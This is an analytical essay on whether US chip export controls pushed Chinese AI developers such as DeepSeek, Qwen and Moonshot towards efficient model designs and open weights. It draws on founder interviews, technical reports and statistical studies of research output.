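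Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to extracts in Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He believed that the largest models in the world used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. He said that to train a model as large as the American ones, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting chips for research.

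He also said that DeepSeek could not afford such a model even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) it was raising. This differs considerably from his position in 2024. If DeepSeek would run out of money before it had enough chips, the export controls cannot be the only cause of the shortage. A start-up in a country without controls might also struggle to match companies that spend many times as much.

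Liang may also have overstated the shortage. He was speaking to people whose money would buy chips, so it suited him to stress how badly DeepSeek needed them. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the H800. Either that guess was much too high or Liang left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer.

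Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the big internet companies received. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang explained that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". A founder has nothing to gain by telling Washington this, which suggests that he was speaking candidly. The remark also suggests that DeepSeek's chip supply was never as tight as the rules alone would have made it.

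### Whether scarcity made them efficient

In 2023 Liang held a view close to the opposite of the scarcity theory. He said innovation was expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, so it could happen only in a sufficiently developed economy. Cost and efficiency, he said, were critical for people who were poor or worked in industries that did not depend on innovation. He pointed out that OpenAI had spent a lot of money before its breakthrough.

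A year later, Liang did connect DeepSeek's technical work with its limited resources. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies were copying that of Meta's Llama. Liang answered that DeepSeek wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and therefore needed designs that got more capability out of limited resources.

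But he also thought that Chinese developers were less efficient than the best foreign ones. He estimated that they needed twice as much compute because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data, which made four times the compute for the same result. The controls had been in force for 21 months by then. He was well placed to know, and his estimate suggests that even if the controls had made Chinese developers more efficient, they had not yet made them as efficient as the Americans.

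He doesn't mention chips either when he describes DeepSeek's best-known early invention, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it runs. A young researcher had studied how earlier designs had developed and thought of an alternative, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Saving memory was more valuable to a company with few chips, so scarcity may explain why DeepSeek gave the idea a whole team, even if it didn't inspire the idea.

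Lin made the case for scarcity most directly at the 2026 conference, where he asked whether rich or poor people were more likely to innovate. He said Qwen's researchers sometimes felt that "the rich waste GPUs" on models that turn out to be useless, while poor developers have to design their algorithms and computing systems to suit each other. With plenty of chips, they would have little incentive to do so. Lin was describing what Hicks called induced innovation, and may have experienced it himself. He did not claim that poverty was an advantage overall. When the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years, he said 20 per cent, and called even that very optimistic.

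Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, argued instead that innovation comes when people have invested a huge amount in something and its efficiency becomes a bottleneck. If a company spends one or two billion (Tang did not name the currency) on scaling up a model and gets very little for it, a more efficient method becomes worth looking for. By this reasoning, as in Salter's objection to Hicks, the biggest spenders have the strongest motive to be efficient.

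Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, thought that Chinese teams were very good at improving on an idea once somebody had shown that it worked, and could do so with few GPUs. He thought they were less willing to try things that might fail, such as giving models a long-term memory, and put this down to culture, the business environment and a later start. His description fits the possibility that Chinese models are cheap to train partly because their developers avoid expensive experiments that might fail.

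Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also spoke about efficiency. Yang's team had doubled what its models learned from each token of training data, an improvement any developer would want. In ChinaTalk's summary of the talk, the purpose was to build better AI agents, which have to work through long tasks, and Yang did not mention a chip shortage.

In the May 2026 meeting Liang gave two explanations for DeepSeek's low costs. One was the outlook of its staff, who he said are ordinary people and know that others have to pay to use the models. He claimed that a commercial company has no motive to make its models very efficient, because it would then have less to charge for. But a company that cuts its costs and keeps its prices the same makes more money. His argument works only for a company that sets its prices as a fixed multiple of its costs, which is roughly what DeepSeek does.

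His other explanation is much closer to the scarcity theory. If compute is limited, a company whose methods use less of it can train a larger model. Big companies may not think this way because they can add more chips, but DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first. He said DeepSeek chose the size of its models according to the chips it had, and was nowhere near the point where making them larger would stop helping. He added in the question session that American companies don't develop the skill of cutting costs because they don't have to.

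Liang and Lin work for different companies and said much the same thing four months apart, one of them in private. That is decent evidence that scarcity directs some of their effort towards efficiency. It is weaker evidence that they are more efficient than they would otherwise have been, because they don't know what they would have done with ten times as many chips, and the story of clever engineers beating a blockade flatters them.

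Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang put China 6 to 18 months behind, mainly because of compute rather than talent. Liang is less sure of the number in the Chinese extracts, where he at one point describes China as two years behind with a twentieth of America's compute. The formula for catching up gives a rough check on these figures. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute needs 1.3 years to match the leader's present model if the compute required falls 10-fold a year, and 2.7 years if it falls 3-fold. At the faster rate, the field's general progress is enough to explain a lag within Liang's 6 to 18 months. At the slower rate, the lag would be longer than either of his estimates, so DeepSeek must have had some other advantage, which could be unusual efficiency, distillation or more chips than he admitted to.

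### Why they say they publish

Liang promised openness before DeepSeek had a model to publish. In May 2023 he said that the company could share most of its training results and still make money. He wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, and did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. He thought big companies would probably tie their models to their own platforms, so openness would also set DeepSeek apart. He already had the A100s, and Nvidia was still selling the H800 in China. Export controls were already in place and could have influenced the promise, but it is hard to see it as a response to running out of chips.

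Liang explained this more fully in 2024. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team and what the team had learned. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, which helped it attract and keep researchers because they enjoy seeing other people build on their work. He called publishing "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also wanted China to contribute to technology after decades of using what others had invented, a view the Chinese government would have welcomed. He said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models because having a strong technical community was more important.

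Lin, by contrast, said chance had a lot to do with why Qwen began publishing its models in August 2023. The team had trained a small model of 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments because it lacked the resources to run every test on one with 7 billion. A junior colleague suggested releasing it. Lin could not see why anyone would want such a weak model, but the colleague explained that many master's and doctoral students could not afford to experiment on anything larger. Phone makers then asked for a size in between, and Qwen went on to add more sizes.

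This is the closest any speaker came to saying that a shortage of compute led to open weights. The Qwen team built the small model because its own resources were limited, and released it because students had even fewer. But developers everywhere test ideas on small models first, and students were short of GPUs long before the United States restricted them. Lin also described benefits of openness that had nothing to do with chips. Outside developers found a fault in Qwen's image editing that the team would never have noticed, and users in Korea and Pakistan asked Qwen to support their languages.

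Tang was more doubtful about what openness had achieved. He warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Most American models are closed, he said, so comparisons among open ones make China look better than it is. He said Chinese developers were publishing models partly to make themselves feel good. These remarks are surprising, and so more believable, coming from the founder of a company that had just sold shares to the public. But Tang also wanted the government to do more for researchers, which gave him some reason to sound worried.

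Liang later told investors that Z.ai published its models as if someone were chasing it, while DeepSeek did so because it wanted to. He was describing a competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of Z.ai's motives, but it does show that at least one founder attributes some of China's open releases to competitive pressure rather than conviction.

Investors wanted to know how DeepSeek could make money from models it gave away. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, so its business income comes from customers who use DeepSeek's service. Liang said DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. He expects an Nvidia chip to last about five years, so it should bring in about six times what it cost, which is the multiple he gave the investors. A competitor can offer the same model, but he believed Alibaba or Tencent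 would have costs several times as high and could not make a profit at DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, another company could accept twenty times and take its customers.

By this calculation, DeepSeek can afford to give away its weights because it runs them more cheaply than anyone else. If the chip shortage helped make DeepSeek efficient, it also indirectly helped make openness affordable. Liang did not draw this connection himself.

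Some of what Liang said also fits the more direct link, in which a company short of chips gains by letting others run its models. He hoped other companies would succeed in running DeepSeek's models, and worried only that they might set the models up badly. According to Ifeng Finance's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), DeepSeek first priced its V4 model high because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of that. DeepSeek seems to have been worried about running short of chips for inference.

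However, Liang also told the investors that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit sales to businesses. He said that at DeepSeek's current prices, another cut would bring in few new customers. He had no reason to hide a connection between chips and openness if there was one. He talked about the shortage throughout the meeting and used it to explain the size of DeepSeek's models, its costs and its gap with the American companies, but in the long extracts that Chinese outlets published, he never gave it as a reason for publishing the weights.

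He talked instead about his staff. He said the company's purpose required openness, and he could not hold people together without that purpose. Ifeng Finance also reports that keeping the team stable was the one thing he would not compromise on. This matches what he had said two years earlier to a very different audience, so it is probably a real motive. He thought frontier research particularly suited a company of DeepSeek's size, because smaller companies lack the resources for it and larger ones find it hard to organise.

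His commitment had become slightly more conditional by 2026, though. In 2024 he said flatly that DeepSeek would not close its models. In 2026 he said that its strongest model would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing it, and that openness did no harm as long as DeepSeek was satisfied with earning six times its costs. Investors have since bought into the company, and they may eventually want it to earn more.

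## What the technical reports show about chip limits

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish long technical reports with their models. Engineers write them for other engineers, who can check many of the details against the published weights and code, so exaggeration is riskier there than in an interview. DeepSeek's engineers name the chip controls as a reason for some of their design choices, mostly about how to move data between chips. But the techniques that saved the most compute solve problems that every developer of large models has, and several of those techniques started at American companies.

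Any company short of chips or money wants to save compute, so efficiency alone is weak evidence that export controls shaped a model's design. A workaround for the H800's slow links between chips is stronger evidence if it would have been pointless on an H100.

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the one large feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router sends each token to eight of 256 experts, and a shared expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3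 Technical Report* (2024).

The design saves a lot of arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek, including Liang Wenfeng, reports that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many. The gap is this wide partly because Llama was unusually large for a dense model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, needs 394 billion operations per token, 1.6 times as many as V3.

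Google researchers did much of the early work on mixtures of experts, including GShard, a system for spreading experts over many chips, and a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, added the shared ones, and found a better way to distribute work among them. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually penalised the model during training for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, so DeepSeek needs hardly any penalty.

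A mixture of experts saves arithmetic, which the H800 did about as well as the H100, but it adds traffic between chips, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. It would therefore be an odd way to deal with the H800's slow links alone. It makes more sense for a company that wants a large model and has few chips of any kind, though it also appeals to companies with plenty of chips. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) describes one of Google's Gemma 4 models, in which each token uses 8 of 128 experts in a layer, alongside a network that processes every token.

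### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes an answer, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries the token's content. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token, and the chip has to read the cache again to produce the next token. With a long document, the chip may spend most of its time waiting for data from memory.

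V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism that can look for different things. The keys and values for each head contain 128 numbers. For each token in each layer, standard attention would therefore store

128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers.

DeepSeek's V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, a method that stores less data. The model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into a single list of 512 numbers, and learns during training how to reconstruct them from it. It stores another 64 numbers to keep track of the token's position, for a total of 576, or one 57th of the standard amount.

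V3 has 61 layers, and each number takes two bytes. The cache for one token is therefore 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, matching the 70.272 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. Standard attention would need about 4 megabytes per token. For a document of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, V3's cache takes 7 gigabytes, compared with 400 for standard attention. DeepSeek runs V3 and R1 for its users on H800s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). With standard attention, the cache for that one document would fill the memory of five H800s, before counting the memory for the model itself.

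The practical saving was smaller, because hardly any large model still used standard attention by then. In 2019 Shazeer had proposed that all the heads share one set of keys and values, and developers later settled on a compromise in which small groups of heads share a set. Llama 3.1 405B does this and stores 516 kilobytes per token, 7.3 times as much as V3, so the novel would take up 52 gigabytes.

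The export controls had not reduced the H800's memory, so latent attention was not compensating for a restriction on the chip. Limited memory is a problem for anyone who serves long documents to many users. South Korean developers can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet a 688-billion-parameter model from the Korean government's AI programme also uses latent attention, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

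### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers have mostly trained language models with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a chip can do up to twice as many multiplications per second, and each number takes half the memory. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors are much larger and may ruin the training run.

One of the two problems DeepSeek had to solve came from outliers. To fit a table of numbers into the 8-bit range, software usually divides everything by the largest entry, so one extreme number pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately so that an outlier would affect only its own group. The groups were runs of 128 for the data passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

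The other problem was the chip's limited precision. Multiplying two matrices requires adding up thousands of products, and the H800's 8-bit circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test, with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It then trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and found that their loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

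All of Nvidia's Hopper chips have these imprecise circuits, including the H100s that American companies were buying. Nvidia had also offered software for 8-bit training for some time. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit training, but companies that keep their methods secret may have used it earlier. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can scale small groups of numbers in hardware, and in 2025 the company published a method for training with 4-bit numbers. The industry was moving towards shorter numbers, and DeepSeek adopted them early, at least among companies that disclose their methods. A shortage of chips may have been one reason.

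One part of the 8-bit work did help with slow links. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that traffic.

### Getting round the H800's slow links

GPUs in a training cluster sit in servers, usually eight to a server. Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs within a server, and a slower network, InfiniBand, connects the servers. Zhao and colleagues write that the H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900 "for regulatory compliance". Their figure, which counts traffic in both directions, supports the Congressional Research Service's 400 over the 300 given by CSIS. DeepSeek could get about 160 gigabytes per second from NVLink in one direction, while each GPU's InfiniBand connection carried 50.

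A model as large as V3 does not fit on one GPU, so engineers must divide it. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and combine their partial results in every layer, which works well if NVLink is fast. DeepSeek avoided this method when training V3 because of the limited NVLink speed, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek instead used pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers, and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

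Both methods can leave GPUs idle. In a pipeline, the GPUs with later layers wait for those with earlier ones. Tokens also had to travel between servers to reach their experts, which took about as long as the calculations themselves. If the GPUs had alternated between calculating and communicating, they would have spent only about half their time calculating.

DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe so that GPUs could calculate and send data at the same time. Training on a batch of data involves a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. DualPipe divides each pass into four steps: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' calculations, and sending the results back. It runs the forward pass for one batch alongside the backward pass for another, so the GPU can calculate for one batch while the other's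 tokens are in transit. Batches also enter the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time GPUs spend waiting.

DeepSeek reports that this let nearly all the communication happen during calculation. But each GPU had to store two copies of its part of the model, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to handle communication, which left 15 per cent fewer for calculation.

The network also affected the model's design. V3's router sends each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs inside. Without this limit, a token might have to go to eight servers. The router sometimes has to skip a high-scoring expert because it is on a server outside those four, so the hardware influenced what the model could learn.

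It is less clear that the export controls led DeepSeek to limit how many servers each token is sent to. The limit saves InfiniBand traffic, and the controls had not slowed InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues say the eight fast network cards in each of their servers compensate for the slow NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight. The limit also depends on NVLink being faster than InfiniBand, so it would work even better with H100s, which have faster NVLink. DeepSeek calculated that an H800 could pass tokens on to about three experts per server without delay. An H100 could manage about seven if its NVLink reached the same share of its nominal speed, and DeepSeek could then have limited each token to two servers. The controls seem to have affected the number of servers allowed more than the decision to set a limit. DeepSeek's V2 model already had a similar rule.

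A workaround for slow links can also recover only the time lost to them. If communication takes as long as calculation, fully overlapping the two halves the training time. That may bring an H800 close to an H100, but it cannot explain why V3 needed a tenth of Llama's arithmetic. The techniques that owe most to the export controls are therefore not the ones that made V3 so cheap to train. DeepSeek also expects DualPipe to reduce waiting even where communication is light, so its usefulness isn't limited to restricted chips.

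The controls had a more obvious effect on the size of the cluster. According to Zhao and colleagues, the network they designed could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek installed just over 2,000. With eight times as many, it could in principle have trained V3 in one week instead of eight, or used the eight weeks to train a much larger model. This is strong evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back, though it does not show that they made the company more efficient.

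The H800 also limits how fast V3 can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that over InfiniBand, V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user, however fast the chips do arithmetic. With Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 newer chips with links of 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200, but those chips are far above the thresholds for sale to China. Software can recover some of the difference. V3 learns to predict the token after the next one as well as the next, and this second prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes answers arrive 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek took the idea from Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta.

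### What the $5.576 million covers

V3's reputation for efficiency rests largely on a training cost of $5.576 million, calculated from 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final stage, in which it learned to behave as an assistant, took 5,000.

DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour to rent an H800, but doubling that would raise the total to only $11.2 million. The reported hours are believable. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations per token takes 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged 386 trillion operations per second. The H800's maximum is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so DeepSeek did not need unusually high performance from its chips.

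The figure excludes salaries, data collection and the cost of serving users, as well as the earlier experiments that DeepSeek says it left out. V3 learned part of its reasoning from the outputs of an early R1 model, a form of distillation, and the cost table has no entry for training that model.

Most of the dispute has been about what to compare the cost figure with. In January 2025 many commentators compared it with the billions that American companies spend on AI in total. Amodei replied that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out six months before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison V3 was several times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times. The cost figure is also compatible with Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips, though the guess is sometimes taken as a refutation. The 2,048 chips that trained V3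 would be about 4 per cent of that stock, and the company needed others for research and for its users.

V3 was cheap to train mostly because it uses a mixture of experts. If DeepSeek had trained a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on the same data, at the same speed and price, the main run would have cost about $52 million.

In January 2026 the chairman of the U.S. House select committee on China said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance with V3 and had made its training much more efficient. If he is right, some of the model's efficiency came from Nvidia, the American company whose chips the export controls restrict.

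### How DeepSeek V4 reads long documents

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and can read a million tokens at once, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V3's method would need a 70-gigabyte cache to handle a million tokens. The amount of computation would be an even bigger problem, because the model would have to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

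V4 alternates between two kinds of attention layer. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one. A small network that needs little compute scores the merged entries, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges many more tokens into each entry but attends to every entry. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most.

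With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that the previous model, V3.2, used, and 10 per cent of the cache. Its cache is about 2 per cent of the size required by a common form of grouped attention. DeepSeek wants long contexts for AI agents, which have to keep track of long tasks, and for reasoning models that write a great deal before answering. American developers want the same things, but savings in inference matter most to a company that has trouble finding enough chips to serve its users.

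DeepSeek's engineers also kept working on communication between chips. They now divide the experts into waves, so that the network moves the tokens for the next wave while the GPU calculates the current one. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software that does not combine communication and calculation. They calculate that V4-Pro needs only one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to keep communication from slowing the calculation, and they advise chip makers not to add bandwidth beyond that ratio. The advice is surprising from a company whose chips had less than half the normal NVLink speed, and it suggests that slow links were no longer its main problem. V4 also dropped the limit on how many servers a token can visit, after DeepSeek reorganised how it divides the work.

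It is unclear which chips DeepSeek trained V4 on. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei confirmed that its chips had played a part, according to Quartz (2026), but nobody outside the companies knows how the work was split between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes insiders who describe difficulties in adapting to new chips, and it links the model's delay to moving the training software to Huawei's. But an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the controls. It is hard to say what kind of shortage V4's engineers faced without knowing which account is right.

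### Moonshot's optimiser and Kimi K3

Moonshot has put much of its effort into making its models learn more from each training step. After every batch of data, software called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, treats each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights together. It writes the change calculated from the data as a product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the change in each direction. It then replaces those strengths with values close to 1, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. The model therefore needs less compute to reach the same quality.

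In early 2025 Moonshot worked out how to use the Muon optimizer in large training runs, partly by controlling the size of updates to the model's weights more carefully, according to Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. Attention scores could still grow out of control, so Moonshot added a cap on them for Kimi K2. It then trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The company used H800s, according to InfoQ (2025).

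Muon mostly saves arithmetic, so it suits a company with too few chips. It is not an adaptation to the H800's slow links. Applying it requires the changes for a whole matrix at once, which is awkward when a developer has spread the matrix over many chips, and DeepSeek had to devise a new way of dividing the work when it adopted Muon for V4. AdamW would have been the easier choice if slow links had been the main concern.

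Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Three quarters of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. These layers keep a fixed-size memory, which the model corrects as it reads, instead of a cache that grows with the text. The remaining layers use DeepSeek's latent attention. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the cache for a million tokens takes up 22.9 gibibytes, about a third of what V3's design would need.

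K3 also changes how layers pass on information. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. K3 has 93 layers, so an early layer's contribution is hard to pick out by the last one. K3 therefore uses attention residuals, which vary how much each layer takes from earlier ones. Connecting every layer to every other would use a lot of computing resources, so K3 groups them into blocks. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design matched a standard one with 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

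In V4, DeepSeek changed the same part of the transformer with a different method, which widens the running total. This increased the traffic between groups of GPUs, and DeepSeek's engineers had to work to keep the delay down to 6.7 per cent. They accepted more communication in return for a better model, which is the opposite of what a developer would do if slow links were the main constraint.

A 20 per cent saving makes training 1.25 times as efficient. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a total improvement of about 2.5 times over K2, which also includes other design changes, better data and better training methods. K2 came out almost exactly a year earlier. Estimates of how fast the whole field improves start at about 2 times a year, and the widely quoted one is 3 times. Moonshot may measure efficiency somewhat differently, but its figure doesn't suggest that it is improving faster than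 the rest of the field.

Moonshot did not name K3's training chips in its announcement, and the accusation that it used restricted Nvidia chips is unresolved. It did run some of its K3 tests on H20s, which Nvidia made for China, instead of the H100s that the official tests call for. It recommends running K3 on systems in which fast links connect 64 or more chips, whereas DeepSeek designed V3 for servers that had only eight GPUs and slow links between them.

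### Qwen, and what other developers do

Alibaba's models have developed in much the same way as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, although Alibaba ought to need these designs less if scarcity drove them. Its Qwen3-Next mixes ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-size memory that researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by giving each row of the memory its own setting for how quickly to forget, instead of one setting per attention head. When another developer replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). MiniMax uses a similar mixture of layers, as genaiassembling points out in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

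It is unclear which chips Alibaba used to train the Qwen models. The table compares the share of parameters each model uses per token. A lower share lets a developer build a larger model with the same amount of computation per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Share | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Nvidia H800 |
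| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | Nvidia H800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Disputed |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Disputed |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Unclear |
| A.X K2, South Korea (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | Developer not under the controls |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 4.4% | Developer not under the controls |
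| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | Developer not under the controls |

The Chinese models use a smaller share than Nvidia's model, whose size *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports, but the Korean and OpenAI models are in about the same range as the Chinese ones. A fuller comparison is impossible because American companies keep the designs of their best models secret. This secrecy may also make DeepSeek and Moonshot look more inventive than they are, since an American company could have been using the same technique for a year without disclosing it.

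Developers build on each other's ideas. V4 uses a small adjustment to attention that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI, and K3's method of spreading work across its experts improves on V3's. Because competitors can adopt a published technique, it remains an advantage only for a developer whose hardware differs from everyone else's.

That leaves little that only restricted chips can explain. DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism in training because NVLink was slow. The slow connection also made DualPipe more urgent and probably influenced how many servers V3's tokens could be sent to. The size of V3's cluster was a direct result of policy. The newest work specific to Chinese conditions concerns Huawei's chips. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before V4's release to adapt Huawei's Ascend systems for inference, and that the leading Chinese models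 still depended on American chips for training. An American company would have little reason to do this work, but the work is meant to make a different chip usable and does not necessarily reduce the compute a model needs.

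## Statistical studies of research output and compute

A technical report describes the choices of one company's engineers, but if the chip controls moved Chinese AI research as a whole towards efficiency, the change should also appear in the papers and code of thousands of other people. Researchers who studied these found growing Chinese interest in efficiency, but little firm evidence linking it to the controls. Others have estimated how much compute it takes to invent an efficient method, and how far a company short of compute can catch up by inventing methods, copying them or distilling other models.

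### Papers about saving compute

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted AI papers that researchers in China and the United States posted on arXiv, a free online archive, from 2022 to the end of 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "quantization", "low-latency" and "GPU-hours", and sorted the matching papers into six topics, including model compression, cheaper training and AI that runs on phones. For each topic and quarter they then calculated

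(C − U) − (C₀ − U₀)

C and U are the Chinese and American counts for that quarter. C₀ and U₀ are the counts for the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. After the controls, the result rose for compression, faster inference, AI on small devices and methods that fine-tune only a small part of a model. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a relative shift in Chinese research towards techniques that depend less on scarce compute.

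The formula uses numbers of papers, though, not the share of papers on each topic. Jin and colleagues also count each author separately, so a paper by eight people in China adds eight entries to the Chinese total. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 entries a quarter, a tenth of them about efficiency. If China then doubles its output and the United States increases its own by a fifth, with both still devoting a tenth to efficiency, the result rises by 80 although neither country has changed its emphasis. China's AI output did grow much faster than America's in these years, as Jin and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper.

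The keywords have their own problems. Meta released its first Llama model in early 2023, which gave universities everywhere something worth compressing, and ChatGPT had made language models the most popular subject in the field a few months earlier. A student in Nanjing with one GPU had good reasons to work on compression whether or not Alibaba could buy H100s. The sample also starts in 2022, which leaves only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether the rise had already begun. (One caption gives 2020 as the baseline, which doesn't fit the description of the method.)

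### Software projects around the dates of US policy

To get closer to cause and effect, Jin and colleagues measured forks on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events. A developer forks a project by making a personal copy of it, usually to change or build on it. The four events were the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the first chip controls that October, the stricter rules of October 2023 and a further revision on 2 December 2024.

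Around these dates, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project in the series they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. That is one extra fork per project every seven weeks, compared with one every 83 weeks in the American series. The difference was largest around the events that directly limited access to chips, as one would expect if the controls had an effect.

However, the two series do not reliably separate Chinese forks from American ones, because Jin and colleagues assigned forks to countries by the time of day. They counted forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and the rest as American, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, and if the study did too, the Chinese series also includes the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Both results are absolute increases, so the series that started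 with more forks would show a larger rise even if the two grew by the same percentage.

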